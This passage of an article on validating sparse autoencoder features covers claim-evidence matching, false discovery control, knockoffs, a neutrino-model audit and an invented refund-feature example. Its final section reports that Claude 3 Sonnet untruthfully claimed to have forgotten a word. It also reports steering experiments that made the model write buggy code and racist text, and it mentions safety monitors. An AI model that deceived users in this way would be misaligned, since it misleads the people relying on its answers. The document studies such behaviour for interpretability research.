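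If a feature is inactive on every token of a prompt, that is enough to rule out its activation as a contributor to the output. The concept may still have played a part through other features.

Guo and colleagues accept that activation statistics are useful for finding candidate features. A dictionary can have more than 100,000 features. Their results suggest narrowing these down by activation, using gradients to decide which candidates to try first, and measuring the effect by intervening at the strength someone plans to use.

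## Which evidence supports which claim

What counts as good evidence about a feature depends on what someone claims about it. The table covers five common claims.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Usual overreach | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This dictionary is more interpretable than that one | The same test on random samples of live features from both, repeated with new examples | Concluding that a particular feature is good, or that the model uses it | The gap disappears or reverses with new examples |
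| This feature tracks concept C | Specificity and sensitivity on new texts that people chose without looking at the feature | Relying on the top examples | It often fires on similar texts without C, or misses many texts with C |
| It fired here because of C | Edits to this input that remove C and keep the rest, and edits that keep C and change the wording | Assuming that a label that is usually right is right here | It still fires after C is gone |
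| The model used it for this answer | Ablation on this input, with a larger effect than ablating similar features | Inferring use from a high activation | The effect is no larger than for the similar features, even after a check for compensation |
| Changing it will change behaviour | The planned edit, at the planned strength, on new prompts | Generalising from a few prompts or from extreme strengths | The behaviour stays the same, or unrelated behaviour changes as much |

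These claims sit at different levels of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level covers what occurs together, the next what happens if someone makes a change, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the ladder to compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods used to support them. It places a hedged claim such as "may encode" at the same level as the unhedged version, which seems right because a hedge shows how confident the author is but doesn't change what evidence the claim needs.

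Causal claims also depend on assumptions. For example, to conclude from a small ablation effect that the model doesn't need a feature, we must assume that no later layer compensates for its removal. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Many offered a validation score as causal support without explaining the assumptions this required. The ten papers were not a random sample. However, a two-person audit of 30 papers found similar results, though its exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

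Passing a test is also weak evidence if a candidate that carries no information can pass it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an extreme example. A simplified model of a physical system should be able to predict its own future, but a model that maps every state to zero does this perfectly. This model passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, but it always failed a second test, which checked whether the simplified model preserved measurements chosen beforehand.

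### Searching thousands of features

Researchers often start with a concept, search a whole dictionary for features associated with it, and report the best matches. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, all irrelevant to the concept, and the test for relevance has a 1% false positive rate. About 164 features will still pass. If instead 50 of the features are relevant and all of them pass, about 213 features will pass in total, more than three quarters of them irrelevant.

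The simplest remedy is to retest those 213 features on held-out data, which the search did not use. Only one or two of the irrelevant features should pass again at the same threshold. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* splits its data this way, using 60% to train the autoencoder, 20% to link features to tokens and 20% for the ablations.

Another remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts all $m$ features by p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the feature is irrelevant. To keep the rate at $q$, it selects the first $k$ features, where $k$ is the largest number for which

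$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

If $q$ is 10% and the 50 relevant features have very small p-values, the procedure would select about 55 features in the example, and five or six of them would be irrelevant. The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or positively related in a particular way, but the p-values of features that often fire together may not meet this condition.

Guo and colleagues used this procedure to choose candidate features for each task. They point out that controlling selection errors doesn't test what intervening on the selected features will do.

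Researchers who run many interventions also need to account for effects that pass by chance. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, about 2.5% of features, or ten of the 405 tested, would pass the cut-off for a supported effect by chance. About 180 passed, so chance can't explain most of them.

A researcher who checks the results after every prompt and stops as soon as the effect seems significant will also report too many false effects. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence intervals that stay valid no matter when the researcher stops, even if earlier results influenced the choice of later interventions. When Asiaee applied them to GPT-2 Small and a small image model, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

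### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls false discoveries with Model-X knockoffs. This method gives every feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the label. A feature counts as real only if it predicts the label better than its copy.

Enkhbayar took 4,096 film-review sentences and the 512 features of a Pythia-70M dictionary with the highest average activation. A classifier then predicted whether each sentence was positive or negative, using the 512 features and their 512 copies. Each feature's score is

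$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its weight on the copy. An irrelevant feature is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. The method selects every feature with a score of at least $t$, where $t$ is the smallest value for which

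$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because more would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

The guarantee limits the average share of false positives to 10% over many repetitions, but the share in a single selection can be higher. It therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 features are false positives. The guarantee also requires an accurate model of how the features vary together. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian model, although sparse features have many exact zeros.

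The paper also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. This doesn't follow, because the method limits false positives but not the number of relevant features it misses. If two features are near-duplicates, neither adds much once the classifier has the other, so the method could reject both. Enkhbayar reads the most negative scores as a sign of misleading features, but irrelevant features also produce negative scores, and the method relies on this. The paper never tested the remaining 32,256 features in the dictionary.

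Enkhbayar acknowledges that knockoffs can't show what a feature means or whether it has a causal role. Like held-out data, knockoffs protect against chance associations but not against a real association with the wrong thing. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that fire more on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these features fired when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. The association with reasoning would probably hold up on new data, since those tokens are more common in reasoning text. Finding out that the features respond to the tokens requires testing the tokens separately from the reasoning.

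### A complete protocol on a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that included all of these steps. The search used PolarBERT, a model that reads light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT condenses each event into 256 numbers, and a final component, the direction head, uses them to estimate where the neutrino came from. Physics data suit this kind of test because researchers can calculate properties such as an event's brightness without relying on human judgment.

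The researchers divided a million simulated events into five separate sets, one each for training the autoencoder, checking its reconstructions, finding candidates, confirming them and intervening. They chose the autoencoder's settings without looking at any physical concept, and set the rules for passing each test before running it on new events.

1. **Association.** They looked for features that distinguish "clean" events from events dominated by auxiliary pulses, which the detector doesn't fully digitise and which are more often noise. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a feature is more active on a random event of the right kind than on a random event of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5, and a main candidate needed at least 0.75.
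2. **Selectivity.** Clean events are also usually brighter, so a brightness feature could look like a cleanliness feature. The researchers therefore compared events with similar total charge (a measure of brightness), pulse counts and directions.
3. **Removal and writing.** They ablated a feature, and separately gave it values from the opposite kind of event. In both tests, the effect on the model's output had to exceed that of other features that fire about as often.

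| Stage | Features left |
|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 1,024 |
| Leading candidates by association | 13 |
| Passed association and matched controls | 2, plus 1 weaker feature |
| Affected the direction head | 0 |

The best feature had an AUROC of 0.91 on new events and 0.79 after matching. It also distinguished bright clean events from dim clean ones, so the researchers labelled it "bright-clean" rather than "clean". The second feature, for auxiliary activity, scored 0.84. A third feature missed the 0.75 threshold, but the researchers kept it because it passed the matched controls. All ten rejected candidates had also missed that threshold, so we can't tell from these results how many false leads the matched controls would have caught on their own.

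Setting the bright-clean feature to zero changed the average direction error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the control features. By comparison, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages moved the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Replacing the feature's values with those from the opposite kind of event also had no clear effect. Even removing a family of 194 features that become less active as auxiliary pulses increase made almost no difference.

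One feature did matter to the direction head. Removing it raised the error by 11 to 15 degrees, and moving it in either direction from its normal value made predictions worse. An audit of the labels alone would have discarded this feature, the most influential of those named, because it failed the selectivity test. It tracks brightness on average but is close to useless for telling whether a particular event is bright.

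Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction error. Setting the bright-clean feature to zero raised this head's predicted error by about 36%. The effect recurred with the corresponding feature in all four dictionaries they trained from different random seeds. The auxiliary feature's effect passed the threshold in only one of the three dictionaries that had such a feature. So a feature that one part of a system doesn't use can be important to another part. But the researchers added the second head themselves, so its results don't show that the original model used the feature.

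### An invented feature, audited from start to finish

Suppose a shop's customer-service model has a dictionary of 16,384 features, and a researcher searches it for one that detects refund requests. On the best match's browser page, all 20 top examples are refund requests, the highest logit weight is on "refund", and the label scores 94% on detection.

**Specificity and sensitivity.** The researcher randomly samples 10,000 new messages, and people who can't see the feature's activations mark the refund requests. The feature counts as firing on a message if it is active on any token in that message.

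| Invented counts | Refund request | Other message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 248 | 54 | 302 |
| Feature does not fire | 152 | 9,546 | 9,698 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Specificity is 82% (248 of 302). Sensitivity is 62% (248 of 400), with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 67%. In 100 of the 152 misses, the customer wrote "money back" instead of "refund", which the browser page could not have shown.

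As a null baseline, the researcher trains autoencoders on 19 randomised copies of the model and selects from each the feature with the highest specificity among those with a sensitivity of at least 50%. Most of these 19 features fire on the word "refund" wherever it appears, and the best has a specificity of 55%. The real feature beats all 19. It would have only a one-in-20 chance of doing so if training the language model made no difference, so its firing pattern probably reflects something the model learned.

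Edits to one message support the claim that the feature fired on it because the customer was asking for a refund. The feature's activation is 6.1 on the original message, "The kettle arrived broken. Can I get a refund?" It falls to 0 when "refund" is changed to "receipt", and to 0.4 when the second sentence is changed to "I already got a refund." It is still 5.8 on "My toaster is faulty. Please refund me."

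**Ablation.** The model's reply starts "We can offer you a", and the researcher measures the probability that the next word is "refund". Over the 248 refund requests on which the feature fires, ablating it lowers the average probability from 71% to 69%. Ablating each of five control features with similar activations lowers it by 0 to 2 percentage points, so the feature's average effect is weak and within the range of the controls. But on the kettle message, ablating the feature lowers the probability from 64% to 51%, while ablating any of the controls lowers it by at most 2 points.

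| Claim | Outcome of the audit |
|---|---|
| The feature tracks refund requests | Survives if stated with its error rates |
| It fired on the kettle message because of the request | Survives |
| The model used it for its reply to the kettle message | Survives for that reply |
| The model generally relies on it to offer refunds | Not supported |
| Switching it off will stop the model from offering refunds | Refuted |
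| This dictionary is more interpretable than another | Not tested |

The shop can still use the feature for counting. If the feature fires on 3,600 messages the next month, the estimated number of refund requests is 3,600 × 0.82 / 0.62, or about 4,800, as long as the error rates haven't changed. The weak ablation effect doesn't prove the feature is irrelevant to the model's replies, because other features may share its role. A sensible next test would be to ablate it together with a feature for "money back".

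### Safety-related features and actual behaviour

Finding a feature doesn't establish what a model does, and this matters most when the feature's label is alarming. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. They warned against inferring too much from the existence of these features, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". They weren't surprised that a model trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots has such features, and they didn't think the finding should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

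Seeing such a feature fire isn't enough to show that the model has malicious goals either. When the researchers asked the model about itself, one of the most active features was for AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity. They suggest that the model might use such a feature to explain that it has been trained to be harmless.

Steering provides stronger evidence, but only about what an edit can cause. When the researchers clamped a feature for unsafe code to five times its observed maximum, the model wrote a program with a memory bug that it otherwise avoided. The model produced racist text when they clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum. The researchers note that this doesn't mean the model would do so in normal operation.

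In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it untruthfully claimed that it had. When they clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. The evidence of untruthfulness was the model's original reply, which anyone could have seen without a sparse autoencoder. The feature gave the researchers a clue about how the reply came about and a way to change it.

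Templeton and colleagues say their work doesn't show that any of these features are useful for safety. They think it's more useful to ask when the features activate, for instance during attempts to get around the model's safety training. A claim about deception in normal use would need evidence from normal use, including how often the model deceives people when the feature is inactive.

### Weights, cost and purpose

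Researchers who accept this matching of claims to evidence can still disagree about which errors to guard against first. Enkhbayar puts statistical control first, arguing that testing hundreds of interventions without correcting for multiple comparisons will produce false positives. Guo and colleagues put the effect of the intended intervention first, because a list of associations can be perfectly controlled for false positives and still be a poor guide to which features to change. Both concerns are valid, but how much weight each deserves depends on how often real studies make each kind of error, and nobody has good figures for that.

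The work and computing power that dictionaries and probes require are also hard to compare. Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary needs to be trained only once to produce millions of features, after which finding a relevant one usually takes only a few prompts. A probe may need a new dataset for every concept. But Templeton and colleagues also think their dictionaries are probably missing most of the model's features, and that finding them all with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. Validating each feature takes further work, such as having people read 10,000 messages in the refund example.

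Whether a dictionary is worth using depends partly on the purpose. For predicting a known quantity from plenty of labelled data, a probe is often the better choice. In the neutrino study, a linear probe distinguished events with large direction errors from those with small ones with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single feature passed validation for that task. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues built probes from only a few examples and couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, though they caution that this doesn't show that probes are worse in general.

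Dictionaries have a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have thought to build a probe for internal conflict before they saw the feature for it fire. In exploration, a false lead wastes only some time. A safety monitor has to meet a much higher standard, because even one missed case could be important.

Researchers can also disagree about whether a well-validated feature counts as a success if the model doesn't use it. The bright-clean feature doesn't help someone trying to explain how PolarBERT estimates direction, but Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues treated it as a sign of unused information. Their second head, built on the same 256 numbers, predicted the direction error for each event. Among the fifth of events with the smallest predicted errors, the median direction error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees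 when they selected events by the best single detector measurement.
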